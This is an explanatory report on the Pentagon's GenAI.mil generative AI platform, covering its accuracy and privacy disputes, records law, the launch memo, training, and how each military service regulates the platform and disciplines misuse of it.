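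GenAI.mil probably uses Google's enterprise search product, although CDAO's launch announcement mentioned only "Google Search". Google had approved the enterprise product for FedRAMP High and IL4 by November 2025, while its guidance treats ordinary search as a feature to turn off. Google's reply to DefenseScoop in December 2025 also suggests the enterprise product, because it linked to a document about how Google curates the search index, a topic that has its own section in the product's manual.

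Even with the enterprise product, a query can leave the protected environment when a user clicks a search suggestion. Google requires customers to display the model's search queries as clickable suggestions next to the answer. Clicking one opens an ordinary Google results page, which sends the query about the rotor part to the public search engine. Whether GenAI.mil shows these suggestions isn't public. If it does, users should check that a suggestion contains nothing they wouldn't type into Google before clicking it.

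### The dispute over accuracy

CDAO claimed that web search reduces hallucinations, and said at the launch that it would also "ensure outputs are reliable". The reasoning is sensible, because text retrieved from the web can correct a model's errors or supply information missing from its training, and the citation markers beside the answer let a user check where a claim came from.

An unnamed defense official disagreed strongly in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), saying that Gemini appeared to draw on a store of cached web content unless the user disabled it. The official conceded that Google had probably favored more authoritative sources, but called the arrangement "still catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Earlier military chatbots answered from documents that a unit had chosen for its own purposes. The official thought this worked well, and argued that people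 working on critical military products need sources they can verify, without uncontrolled web material mixed in.

Users could turn the web search feature off, but the official didn't expect that to help much. The official said the department had offered no training on the tool, and that an average user would not know to look for the setting or understand why it mattered. Google Cloud also lets administrators disable ordinary Google Search for every request at once.

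A Google representative told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil uses "multimodal RAG", meaning retrieval that works on images and other media as well as text, and sent the link about the index. Google did not answer the specific questions, including whether users were right to worry about accuracy.

A model with web search will usually answer a question about a new visa rule or yesterday's earthquake better than one without it, so "in any context" goes too far. Old material is probably not the main problem. If GenAI.mil uses the enterprise index, Google refreshes all of it every 24 hours and the fastest-changing pages every six hours. The official also seemed more comfortable with information already embedded in the model, but that is a weak alternative because the user can't see which document it came from.

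The official's argument is stronger for work that has one correct source. If a mechanic asks for the torque on a bolt, the right answer is in the current manual for that aircraft. A web page about the civilian version may give a different but equally convincing number, and a citation helps only if the mechanic opens it and notices the difference. CDAO's claim that web search ensures reliable answers is therefore also too strong. Neither side published a test of Gemini with the search on and off, which would measure how large either effect is.

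By the summer of 2026 the department was giving users more ways to avoid the open web. The Defense Standardization Program's August briefing, *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), recommended uploading the relevant standard and having the model answer from it. It described retrieval as restricting the model to the uploaded text. Retrieval is meant to do that, but a model can still add things from its training, so users have to check the answer against the document. The briefing also covered answers from the military's own databases, and since June the department had been adding its policy library to the site. These changes partly address the official's complaint, but only for users who know to use them.

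### Who can read a chat

Soon after the launch, service members and officials asked DefenseScoop where their prompts were going, who could see them, and whether the companies would use them to improve their models. Some worried that without clear rules on storage and logging, the site could expose information by accident. One reservist said that the chatbot "feels like a friend" and that users needed to realize their questions might not be private.

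Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran who runs the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, had heard similar concerns. He thought people would paste in too much, such as internal emails or planning details, because more context gets a better answer, and that a .mil address would not stop them. Saltsman sells a competing kind of product, but this seems right, since people will want to share more with a chatbot the better it works.

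Google's promise covers training, at least for its public models. The Pentagon's research and engineering office did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions before publication. GenAI.mil has its own terms of use and a page of frequently asked questions, where people who can log in may find more detail. As of December 2026, there appears to be no official public information on how long the site keeps chats, who in the department can read them, or whether anyone reviews them routinely.

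The General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency, published such answers in a June 2026 privacy assessment of its own use of USAi, the AI platform it runs (GSA, 2026). GSA keeps raw prompts and answers for 30 days for security and troubleshooting, then deletes or sanitizes them. It keeps redacted versions for analysis. The assessment lists who may receive the data, including the AI companies, whose contracts forbid training on it. GSA also tells users that the chatbot creates search queries from their prompts only when web search is on. None of this reveals how GenAI.mil works, but the Pentagon could presumably publish the same facts about it without helping an enemy much.

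Until it does, GenAI.mil's users should assume that the department can read what they type. They are on a military network, and in its IL5 guide Google tells customers to collect logs for their security teams. The guide's list of logs doesn't specifically mention the text of prompts, but saved chats have to be stored somewhere, and Google's platform lets a customer record every request and answer.

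### Whether chats are government records

Federal law requires agencies to preserve certain records, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the public request them. Whether a conversation with Gemini counts as a record depends mostly on what the user does with it. The National Archives, which oversees federal records, explains in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that merely using an AI platform doesn't create a record.

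If the officer asks Gemini questions out of curiosity and never uses the answers, the chat is probably not a record. If the officer sends Gemini's summary of inspections to the squadron commander, who uses it to plan the exercise, the summary probably is a record. A prompt can also become a record when an agency saves it in its own system and staff share it or use it for official purposes. An unused log usually isn't a record, but it becomes one if the security office uses it to investigate the officer.

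Agencies don't have to keep every record forever. The National Archives lets them destroy records needed for less than 180 days once those records are no longer useful, unless a legal or financial obligation requires keeping them. An agency can also destroy a record that was only a step toward another record, such as a draft, once the later one exists. How long an agency must keep a record depends more on its content than on the tool used to create it, so a report that Gemini helped write follows the same schedule as any other report.

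The Army set stricter rules in August 2025, about four months before GenAI.mil opened. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025) requires the owners of AI systems to capture prompts and answers as potential records, then determine which ones qualify. One passage goes further and tells them to retain "all user interactions" as official records, which is hard to reconcile with that later sorting or with the National Archives' more selective approach. The Army also tells its personnel that they must disclose prompts and AI content from official business in response to FOIA requests. FOIA's exemptions still apply, so a requester would not necessarily receive the squadron's schedule.

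It is unclear how far the Army's rules apply to GenAI.mil. Soldiers must make disclosures whichever government system they use, but the duty to capture and store prompts falls on the owners of Army systems, and the Army doesn't own GenAI.mil. The department has not published a records schedule or FOIA instructions for the site as a whole. Someone who wanted an Army officer's prompts might therefore have to ask both the Army and the Pentagon office that runs the site, and either could reply that the other holds them.

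## What staff were told at the launch in December 2025

Many staff first heard of GenAI.mil from a pop-up that appeared when they logged in to their government computers on 9 December 2025. It showed a stylized logo, a line about victory belonging to people who embrace innovation, a link, and the words "I want YOU to use AI." A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's news service, reports that others suspected a cybersecurity test. Their suspicion was reasonable, because security training teaches people to distrust unexpected messages with links.

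Lopez writes that these doubts were gone by the next morning. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had emailed the workforce and posted a video, and posters around the Pentagon showed him pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam. Several officials had known for months that the site was coming but had not expected this kind of launch. Fortune (2026), looking back on DefenseScoop's reporting, called the launch hasty and said some staff had not known about the project.

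### Hegseth's memo

The email contained the text of a memo from Hegseth to all personnel, the Department of War's *Harness Artificial Intelligence Now with GenAI* (2025). The journalist Ken Klippenstein posted an image of the full memo, and there is little reason to doubt it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), a message to its whole workforce, cites a memo with the same title and date, and Lopez's quotations match the image almost word for word. Arroyo's *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (2025) quotes the main instruction with an extra word, "daily", before "workflows", which probably comes from another sentence of the memo.

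The memo has fewer than 300 words. Hegseth names four uses for Gemini: writing documents, asking questions, doing deep research and formatting content. He writes that Gemini is certified up to Impact Level 5 and "fully authorized to handle CUI", and that people can reach it on NIPRNet with a common access card. He instructs all staff to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately." He wants AI to be a "teammate" and part of everyone's "battle rhythm", the military's term for a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings and reports.

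It is unclear how binding Hegseth's message was. He wrote "I expect", which is close to an order from a defense secretary, and one senior Army official took it as a department-wide mandate, whereas using the earlier AI tools had felt optional. But Hegseth set no deadline, minimum amount of use or penalty. By the official count of September 2026, only about 1.7 million of the three million people he addressed had ever used the site.

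Hegseth left out most of what a new user would need to know. He did not mention personal, medical or classified data, or warn that Gemini makes mistakes. He also did not tell people where to find training, the terms of use or someone who could answer questions.

The most serious omission was the ban on personal data, because he had just told everyone that CUI was allowed. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an instruction from that July, explicitly classifies personal and health information as CUI. A clerk who had read only the memo could reasonably have uploaded a call list with home addresses, although the site prohibited personal data.

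Staff also got different descriptions of the tool's purpose. The memo covers office work. Hegseth promised in his video, which Breaking Defense quoted, that the site's models could analyze video and imagery "at unprecedented speed". Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge, spoke of organizational, intelligence and warfighting uses, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025).

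### The banner and the terms of use

People who followed the link found more guidance on the site. Lopez describes a green banner at the top of the page with reminders of what users can and can't share. Lane repeats this description in an Air Force article, *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*, but neither writer gives the wording. The banner probably included the ban on personal data, which DefenseScoop's sources knew about. The site also reminded users to double-check its answers.

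A banner is a better place for such a warning than a memo because people see it when they are about to paste something in, but it has little room for explanation. A sergeant might know that personal data was off limits but not whether that included a duty roster with only names and ranks.

A military reservist told DefenseScoop that the site's section on policies and terms of use left users to find the resources and explanations themselves. The terms are not public, so outsiders can't judge how thorough they were.

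### Older rules that still applied

The department already had rules on generative AI, though Hegseth did not refer to them. The main one for ordinary users was the interim guidance of October 2023, the first product of Task Force Lima, a team that senior defense officials had set up within CDAO to study the technology. The department kept the document internal, but a spokesperson summarized it for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*:

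- Organizations should document the risks of each use, decide which ones they can accept and plan how to reduce the rest. The department preferred this to banning the tools.
- Staff may not enter classified information or CUI into publicly available tools. Anything they do enter must have approval for public release.
- Staff are accountable for decisions they make with AI's help, and should verify what it produces.
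- The department encourages labels on documents that people create with AI.

The ban on CUI covers public tools, so it barred staff from uploading CUI to the consumer version of Gemini but not to GenAI.mil. The points on accountability and checking applied to both tools and added a warning missing from Hegseth's memo.

The guidance, which officials called "interim", was still in force after the launch, at least for Marines. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), an order from January, relies on it and gives its date as 15 October 2023. Semper Admin Portal still listed the guidance as an authority in late November 2026. There is no public sign that the department withdrew it for anyone else.

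CDAO then issued a memo on "guidelines and guardrails" and, in December 2024, a toolkit for putting the memo into practice. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit includes a guide for deciding whether generative AI suits a task and 33 new tools for dealing with its risks. The toolkit is meant for people who run AI projects and would be little help to someone who wants to shorten an email.

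Public affairs staff had by far the most detailed rules. If a public affairs sergeant used Gemini to write the main content of a press release, someone had to verify it before publication, and the release needed a notice that AI had helped. The sergeant also had to report recurring strange answers and the prompts that produced them. A supply sergeant using the same tool for an internal memo had no such instructions from the department.

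Existing training covered some of the gaps. The U.S. Army (2025) requires all its personnel to take annual courses on information security, CUI, cybersecurity and records. Soldiers should therefore have known how to handle a CUI document in December 2025, but not necessarily that a chatbot can invent a regulation.

### The training on offer

CDAO announced on launch day that all employees could get free training, with sessions to "build confidence in using AI". Lopez's article the next day gave the address of an online training page. Yet the defense official who criticized Gemini's web search complained that there was no training. Most likely the material was online and few people knew about it. The Marine Corps order describes it as "self-help".

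The contents of the online modules aren't public, but *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* (Highland, 2026) describes a live session at Tinker Air Force Base in July 2026. Facilitators taught people to write better prompts and to build agents, including one that answers questions about uniforms from the official dress instruction. They told the audience that users remain accountable for checking the output. The article doesn't mention any teaching about which data users shouldn't enter.

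Google held regular training and office hours with CDAO, according to *Gemini for Government*, a Google announcement (Kelly, 2026). Air University, the Air Force's education center, also advertises free courses from Google and OpenAI, with registration through GenAI.mil. A supplier knows its product well but also wants people to use it more, which may be why the sessions seem to focus on what the tools can do.

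Staff wanted training. Latecomers at Tinker stood along the walls, and Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up and there was still a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop. Those 50,000 were about 3 percent of the site's users at the time, although others may have used the online modules without signing up.

It is doubtful that training ever became compulsory for everyone. The strongest evidence that it did is a Defense Logistics Agency briefing from August 2026. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026) states that all users "must complete training" on rules of behavior, data security and how to identify hallucinations, but it cites no order. A backup slide shows the prompt used to start the briefing, so an AI model apparently drafted at least some of it. The model may have invented the training requirement, or it may be a real rule that the department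 hasn't published.

Other evidence suggests that training requirements varied. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) gave all active-duty and reserve Marines until the end of 2026 to take a 45-minute online course. Civilians were "highly encouraged" but not required to take it. The order does not make the course a condition for using GenAI.mil, so a Marine could use the site for a year before taking it. Marines who take the course on a personal device can do the exercises with a commercial chatbot, because GenAI.mil won't open on those devices. The course's stated goal, which is ambitious for its length, is for Marines to have "an intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools". In late November, Semper Admin Portal listed the course as mandatory while still describing GenAI.mil's own training as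 self-help.

### What users thought of the guidance

A little over a week after the launch, DefenseScoop published interviews with current and former defense personnel, from senior officials to junior troops, and with industry experts. Most spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The article is the best evidence of how staff reacted, but DefenseScoop did not say how many people it interviewed, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

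Their main complaint was that the department had released no comprehensive guide or formal training, and little guidance beyond the ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit said that the tool had "literally been shoved into our face" without anyone addressing people's concerns. He wanted "a very specific left and right", a firing-range term for limits, on which tasks to use AI for and how. He did not feel forced to use the tool and had decided not to for now. He said that other troops he knew also doubted how well it worked.

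Others started using it. An infantry corporal who had previously used only commercial chatbots wrote standard operating procedures for his whole company with Gemini's help. He gave it an outline and his goals, and found that it covered things he hadn't considered. His superiors were pleased. He thought younger soldiers were more willing to accept the tool than their leaders, whom he compared to teachers who forbid students to cite Wikipedia. He insisted on proofreading and fact-checking everything.

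The reservist had a more mixed experience. He used Gemini to help with 60-day training plans, which were fine except that they lacked the military's standard terms and contained some "AI slop", meaning generic filler. He still expected the site to save time eventually, but he worried about fellow reservists who had little or no experience with generative AI.

The corporal and the Air Force leader disagreed less than it seems. The corporal knew how his company worked, so he could judge the result of his task himself. People were much less sure about tasks where a mistake could hurt someone. Some asked whether troops should use Gemini to assess the risks of a rifle range or analyze the weather for a drone flight, and who would be to blame if an error caused an injury or death. The interim guidance had largely settled the question of blame in 2023 by making staff accountable for decisions they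 make with AI's help. The guidance had apparently not reached the people who were still asking.

### The department's case for speed

Michael argued that the military had fallen behind and that people would learn by using the tools. He said at the launch that the department had "very little to show" for the previous five years of AI, and a few days earlier he had said it was "vastly under-utilizing AI relative to the general population". In June 2026 he said that before the launch people did not know where to go for AI or what they could use it for, and that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that." He pointed out that many of them already used AI in their private lives.

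A stronger argument for launching quickly is that, according to some of DefenseScoop's sources, personnel were already using commercial models for awards, emails and performance reviews. One official worried that military data would leak that way. Each month of preparation would have left those people on public chatbots, which were probably less safe than a secure site with little instruction.

Michael also compared the rules to policies on the misuse of web browsers. The comparison works for searches that the department forbids, but less well for the mistakes that worried the people DefenseScoop interviewed, because a browser doesn't write risk assessments that seem plausible but contain errors.

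Speed also doesn't explain why the memo came without a page of basic rules, which would take no longer to write for three million people than for a smaller organization. The U.S. Coast Guard, which is much smaller and outside the department, had rules of behavior for generative AI dated 9 December, the same day as Hegseth's memo. When it announced GenAI.mil to its people eight days later, it told them to read those rules in full and complete courses on privacy and cybersecurity.

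In February 2026, DefenseScoop still found the department "broadly unforthcoming" about how it was resolving users' concerns. By June, Michael was saying the policies were "written out clearly". The clearest public policies had come from the individual services, which began issuing their own orders in January.

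## The orders of the Marine Corps, the Navy and the other services

The Marine Corps issued the most complete of the services' public orders, MARADMIN 018/26, on 21 January 2026, six weeks after the launch. A MARADMIN is an administrative message from headquarters to the whole service. Lieutenant General M. G. Carter, the Deputy Commandant for Information, released this one. It is short, but it covers several things that Hegseth left out of his memo.

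Marines had relied on other services' chatbots, and the Air Force had just closed one of them, NIPRGPT. In DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform*, Captain Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, called GenAI.mil "the first true enterprise solution" for Marines. He said the service would help people move their data from NIPRGPT as needed in high-priority cases.

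### Who may use the site, and with which data

The U.S. Marine Corps authorizes all Marines, civilian employees and contractors to use GenAI.mil immediately, but only on government-furnished equipment. That seems to rule out connecting remotely from a personal laptop. Semper Admin Portal lists using personal devices among Marines' common errors.

The order approves the site for CUI and bars personally identifiable information, protected health information and classified information. It has no definitions or examples, so it's unclear whether a Marine may upload an award nomination, which needs a name and a rank. The department later lifted part of the ban on personal data, so this paragraph of the order is out of date.

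Carter also listed improvements the department was planning but gave no dates. They included access on classified networks, links to Marine Corps data and connections to other software. The ban on classified information applied in the meantime.

### Checking the answers

Carter warned that generative AI is "non-deterministic" (it can answer the same question differently each time) and that its answers may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Everyone must therefore evaluate and verify the site's output before using it for official purposes.

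The order refers, by way of another message, to the *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is more detailed and sterner. Users should "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". They are responsible for what they type and have "no expectations of privacy" in it. This is the closest thing to an official public answer on who can read users' chats, although it covers only the Marine Corps and doesn't identify the readers.

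The 2024 guidance also makes users responsible for labeling any document they created even partly with generative AI, but leaves some room for judgment about citations. Semper Admin's *Practical SI Use for Marines* ("SI" is its term for AI) is looser, requiring labels on altered images and video but no formal label on written work. This is probably because the page relies on a message about AI in public communication and doesn't list the general guidance among its references. Labeling the document is the safer choice for a Marine.

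The same page recommends checking every fact, citation and number against an authoritative source, and warns that a model may cite a MARADMIN that doesn't exist. This is good advice for a one-page memo. It is less practical for a summary of a 300-page regulation, because a complete check means reading the regulation, which removes most of the reason to use Gemini. Neither the order nor the 2024 guidance explains how much checking is enough. People will probably check a distance in a rifle range plan more carefully than a date in a newsletter, which seems right because a mistake in the distance could do more harm.

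### Who answers for a mistake

In one sentence, the order makes the user accountable for any product derived from the system. This works well when one person does the whole job, but several people often work on a military document. If a sergeant drafts a range plan with Gemini, a lieutenant edits it and a captain signs it, only the sergeant was a user. The captain would still be responsible for the signed plan, so the rule most likely adds to a commander's ordinary responsibility rather than replacing it.

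The Navy's 2023 guidance on language models had put more of the burden on leaders. It made an organization's leadership responsible and accountable for users' violations and for unintended consequences, according to Federal News Network. MARADMIN 018/26 cites Navy guidance from September 2023, apparently the same document, among its authorities. But the Marine Corps had already marked that guidance as superseded in a December 2024 reference list. It is therefore unclear whether a Marine commander is still answerable under that rule for a subordinate's misuse of a chatbot.

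### Other AI tools for Marines

Carter wrote that the order "does not strictly limit" other platforms. CamoGPT and any other system that meets the requirements for government networks remain authorized for their approved purposes. But a command must get approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information before it develops, buys or fields its own generative AI.

Air & Space Forces Magazine therefore exaggerated when it called GenAI.mil "the only approved AI platform". The 2024 guidance discourages Marine commanders from banning AI but doesn't prohibit a ban.

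In July 2026, MARADMIN 325/26, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026), named six standard platforms, including GenAI.mil and Maven. A unit that needs something else must now go to a functional area manager, an official who oversees the software for a field such as logistics. Software that units build on the standard platforms needs no further cybersecurity approval if it stays within the platform's authority to operate, but the Marine Corps reviews it every quarter.

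Neither message explains how the managers' role fits with the Deputy Commandant's approval. Since the same office released both, requests probably go to the manager first, and the Deputy Commandant still makes the final decision.

### The Navy's mandate

A week after the Marine Corps order, on 28 January, the Navy issued a memo that made GenAI.mil mandatory. It came from three senior officials: the assistant secretary for research, development and acquisition, the principal military deputy, and the chief information officer. The memo itself does not appear to be public. The fullest account is by Edwards (2026), in *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*, and it includes three deadlines:

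- Within 15 days, by 12 February, commands had to report all their current and planned generative AI, on classified and unclassified systems, to a task force under the chief information officer. The Navy secretary would then get a combined report.
- Within 45 days, by 14 March, the owners of those tools would receive notice to start consolidating them.
- By 30 April, every organization had to move to GenAI.mil.

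An owner who got the notice on the last possible day would have had less than seven weeks to move users, files and any connected software. Like the Marine Corps order, the Navy's data rules allow CUI and prohibit personal and health information.

A Navy spokesperson confirmed to DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil was "the mandated platform" for all users in the Department of the Navy. Edwards describes the site as the Navy's designated service for generative AI with CUI and at IL5, so the mandate more likely means that sailors must use GenAI.mil when they use generative AI for such work, not that they must use AI. On that reading, a sailor who doesn't use AI would break no Navy rule, regardless of what Hegseth expected.

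The Marine Corps's instructions conflict with those of the Department of the Navy, which has authority over it. On 21 January, the Marine Corps told its people that they could keep CamoGPT, but a week later the department mandated one platform for everybody. Semper Admin Portal still listed CamoGPT as authorized in late November, almost seven months after the deadline. The Navy may have wanted to eliminate duplicate general-purpose chatbots while leaving specialized tools alone, but confirming this would require the memo's text.

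### What became of the Navy's deadlines

The consolidation is part of Operation Cattle Drive, a campaign the Navy began in 2020 to shut down outdated and duplicate software. In DefenseScoop's *Navy hustling to modernize hundreds of legacy IT systems via Cattle Drive* (2026), acting chief information officer Barry Tanner said that the Navy had recently identified more than 200 systems to replace or modernize and had turned off 25 of them. He said the Navy is "just really not good at turning things off," partly because earlier efforts were not tied to the budget. The Navy now reviews the retired systems and their funding every summer.

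In April 2026 Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, said that GenAI.mil had received the rating the Navy reserves for fully deployed services, according to MeriTalk. The Navy had recorded hundreds of uses for it. He also called shutting down old systems a persistent challenge for the Navy, which has thousands of applications and more than 100 data environments.

The Navy doesn't seem to have published how many commands met the 30 April deadline. The Marine Corps' July message cites a 13 July Navy memo as a call to action for "Operation Cattle Drive 2.0" and enterprise services, which suggests there was still a lot to do.

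The Navy also promised to update the January memo twice a year, so the first update was due in late July, but none appears to be public. The July memo might contain one, though its description suggests a wider campaign against old software. An early-spring memo from the chief information officer covers training and measuring how much time AI saves, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. If the Navy never updated the January memo, the memo's ban on personal data may still formally apply, even though the site's own limits have changed.

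### The Coast Guard's message

The Coast Guard announced GenAI.mil on 17 December 2025 in a service-wide message, ALCOAST 498/25. It presented the site as an addition to CamoGPT, NIPRGPT and DHSChat, the Department of Homeland Security's chatbot. NIPRGPT was due to end two weeks later. The Coast Guard also approved Microsoft's Copilot Chat for desktop computers and government phones.

The message urges everyone to use these tools but doesn't require it. Users must follow the Coast Guard's rules of behavior for generative AI. People with professional licenses must also follow their profession's rules, so a Coast Guard lawyer who drafts a brief with Gemini has to consider a lawyer's duties to clients and courts. The Marine Corps order has no equivalent requirement.

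The message doesn't list the data that users must keep out of GenAI.mil. The rules of behavior, which are on an internal site, may do so. Such limits can vary considerably. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools*, which covers the older chatbots, allows CUI in CamoGPT and NIPRGPT. DHSChat may also hold personal information and sensitive law enforcement information, but not CUI with special designations. If the guide still applied that winter, a Coast Guard clerk had an approved chatbot for a list of home addresses, unlike a Marine clerk who had only GenAI.mil.

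*Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) describes a Homeland Security policy that bars Coast Guard members from using commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT for work. The policy came before GenAI.mil, and the December message shows that it doesn't prevent members from using Gemini there.

### The Army, the Air Force and the Space Force

None of these three services appears to have published its own list of data for GenAI.mil. Their people have to follow the site's terms and the department's general rules.

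The Army gave its people the most choice of AI tools. In DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026), Army spokesman Colonel Dave Butler said GenAI.mil was available to the entire Army and that "we're using it today and every day". The Army was also keeping its Enterprise LLM Workspace, which offered more than 23 models, and CamoGPT, which had gone back to being a research tool for testing agents and other new features. DefenseScoop reports that CamoGPT can handle CUI and some classified information. So a soldier can't assume that a document allowed in one tool is allowed in another.

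The Army does have general rules. *Army CIO Leonel Garciga Releases Policy Guidance for Generative AI Software* (Cooper, 2024) describes an earlier memo on developing and using generative AI. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), the memo that treats prompts as potential records, also has a section on privacy. Personnel must follow existing privacy law when they write prompts, collect as little data as possible, and word prompts so that the answers don't disclose sensitive information. The memo doesn't ban entering personal data outright.

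The Air Force mostly told its people to leave NIPRGPT, its older generative AI tool. In a December memo, its data and AI office instructed users to move their work to GenAI.mil or another approved system by the end of the month, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The office said GenAI.mil might not meet every need and that it was working on the gaps. It provided no export tool, and uploaded files would not move automatically. Saved chats would be deleted, so users had about three weeks to copy anything important into official storage.

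Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, whose department includes the Space Force, announced on X that both services had "officially adopted" GenAI.mil, as Perez reported for MeriTalk. In September 2023 the Space Force had temporarily banned the use of government data in web-based generative AI over data security concerns, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). GenAI.mil's approval for CUI addresses much of that concern, but not the risk of wrong answers.

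### The services compared

The table gives the position in early 2026, before the change on personal data. Classified information was off limits for everyone on GenAI.mil.

| Service | Is GenAI.mil mandatory? | Other data barred from it | Other AI tools | Who approves exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | It is the standard tool for general work, with no stated penalty for not using it | Personal and health information | Approved tools such as CamoGPT | Deputy Commandant for Information |
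| Navy | Yes, for generative AI with CUI, by 30 April | Personal and health information | Commands had to report them and begin consolidating | Not public |
| Coast Guard | No | Not public | DHSChat, CamoGPT, Copilot Chat | Not stated; the Office of Data and AI is the authority on AI |
| Army | No | No separate Army list found | CamoGPT and the Enterprise LLM Workspace | Not stated for GenAI.mil |
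| Air Force and Space Force | It is the standard tool, and NIPRGPT users had to leave | No separate list found | "Other approved systems" | Not stated; the data and AI office handles gaps |

Even where a service made the site its standard tool, many people didn't use it. In July 2026 Clark, by then a major, told a MeriTalk event that some Marines "just jump in and use it. Some don't." He said some were very hesitant. He proposed training and practical examples, and didn't mention enforcement.

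### What happens after someone enters forbidden data

MARADMIN 018/26 sets no penalties. The 2024 Marine Corps guidance leaves misuse of government software to existing policy. The consequences of misuse therefore come from general rules on security, privacy and discipline, and depend on what the person entered.

Classified information is the most serious case. The military's usual procedure for a spill is older than chatbots and goes roughly like this:

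1. Whoever notices the spill reports it to a security manager at once, without repeating the classified text.
2. Technicians isolate the affected files and accounts and preserve a record of what happened.
3. An inquiry establishes what leaked, who could have seen it, and whether the cause was carelessness or intent.
4. The people who run the system remove the data from every place it reached.
5. The commander or employer decides on any discipline.

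Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, allows sanctions for both negligent and deliberate breaches. The sanctions range from a reprimand to suspension without pay, dismissal and loss of access to classified information, and can also apply to civilians and contractors. Semper Admin Portal, which is a guide and not an order, warns Marines that entering health records or classified information is a security violation that "leads to administrative or disciplinary action". This wording makes punishment sound more automatic than it is. For example, a Marine who uploaded a Secret paragraph because someone else had left off the marking would have a good defense.

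In March 2026, the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) reminded all agencies that staff may not enter classified information or CUI into AI systems that are "Internet-enabled", connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connected to environments without the right approval. Read literally, this could bar CUI from GenAI.mil, which searches the web and runs on Google's computers. ISOO probably meant only connections that lack approval. The same notice calls it common in regulated settings for systems to take in outside information without passing on what users enter, which is how GenAI.mil is supposed to work.

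In a March 2026 privacy guide, the Department of the Navy (2026) explains that its privacy office gives a command further instructions after receiving a report of a personal data breach. The guide also includes a warning for mailed packages of personal records that misuse "may result in both civil and criminal penalties". That warning concerns paper, and it doesn't mean that a sailor who pastes a phone number into Gemini has committed a crime. Pasting the number may not even count as a breach, since the number stays on a protected government system. It would still violate the Navy's January rule, and the sailor's command could impose discipline for that.

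### The articles of military law

Service members are also subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), the criminal law of the armed forces. The code has no article on AI, but in *Generative AI at the DoW*, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, a firm that defends service members, argues that several existing articles cover misuse of AI. This legal opinion comes from a firm looking for clients and cites no actual cases. Its main example is an executive officer who uses GenAI.mil to write a weekly situation report and includes classified information.

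Article 92, which covers disobeying orders and neglecting duties, fits this example best. The firm suggests that the officer may have violated a general order, such as a policy on AI or cybersecurity. MARADMIN 018/26 might be a weak basis for that charge because it lacks the warning that violations are punishable, which orders meant for prosecution often include. A prosecutor could instead rely on the stricter rules for classified information or charge the officer with dereliction of duty, for which negligence can be enough.

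Article 107, on false official statements, requires that a person knew the statement was false and intended to deceive. The firm's reading therefore seems too broad, because it tells service members that they are responsible for any false official statement that results when the AI hallucinates. An officer who signs a report without noticing that Gemini invented a number hasn't lied, though the carelessness could still be dereliction. The Marine Corps' duty to verify output makes it harder for a Marine accused of dereliction to claim that checking was optional.

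Article 134 covers conduct that harms good order and discipline or discredits the armed forces. It is broad enough that a prosecutor could try to apply it to misuse that no other article covers. The firm says only that irresponsible use of AI "may well" qualify.

Most cases would probably never reach a court. A commander can impose nonjudicial punishment under Article 15, such as extra duties, loss of pay or, for enlisted members, a lower rank. The firm also warns about losing a security clearance, which can end a career in the military or with a contractor. Civilian employees are generally outside the UCMJ, so a civilian clerk might lose two weeks' pay for the same careless prompt that might get a corporal demoted.

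As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of anyone being punished for something they typed into GenAI.mil. The military rarely publicizes minor discipline, so there may have been cases that were not made public.

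## Personal and medical data: the ban and its partial lifting

In January 2026 a Marine clerk could upload a CUI repair manual to GenAI.mil but not a list of the mechanics who used the manual, even though such a list is normally CUI too. The Department of the Navy's *User's Guide to Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (2026), for example, requires a CUI cover sheet inside any package of personal records that staff mail.

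The U.S. Marine Corps approved the site for CUI in one sentence of its January order and banned PII in the next, without explaining how to reconcile the two. They are consistent only if the ban on PII is an exception to the approval for CUI.

The earlier chatbot NIPRGPT had the same exception. According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), it also ran at IL5 with protections for CUI, but users could not enter PII, information protected by the Privacy Act, or health information protected by HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. They also could not enter export-controlled data, which would have excluded many aircraft repair manuals.

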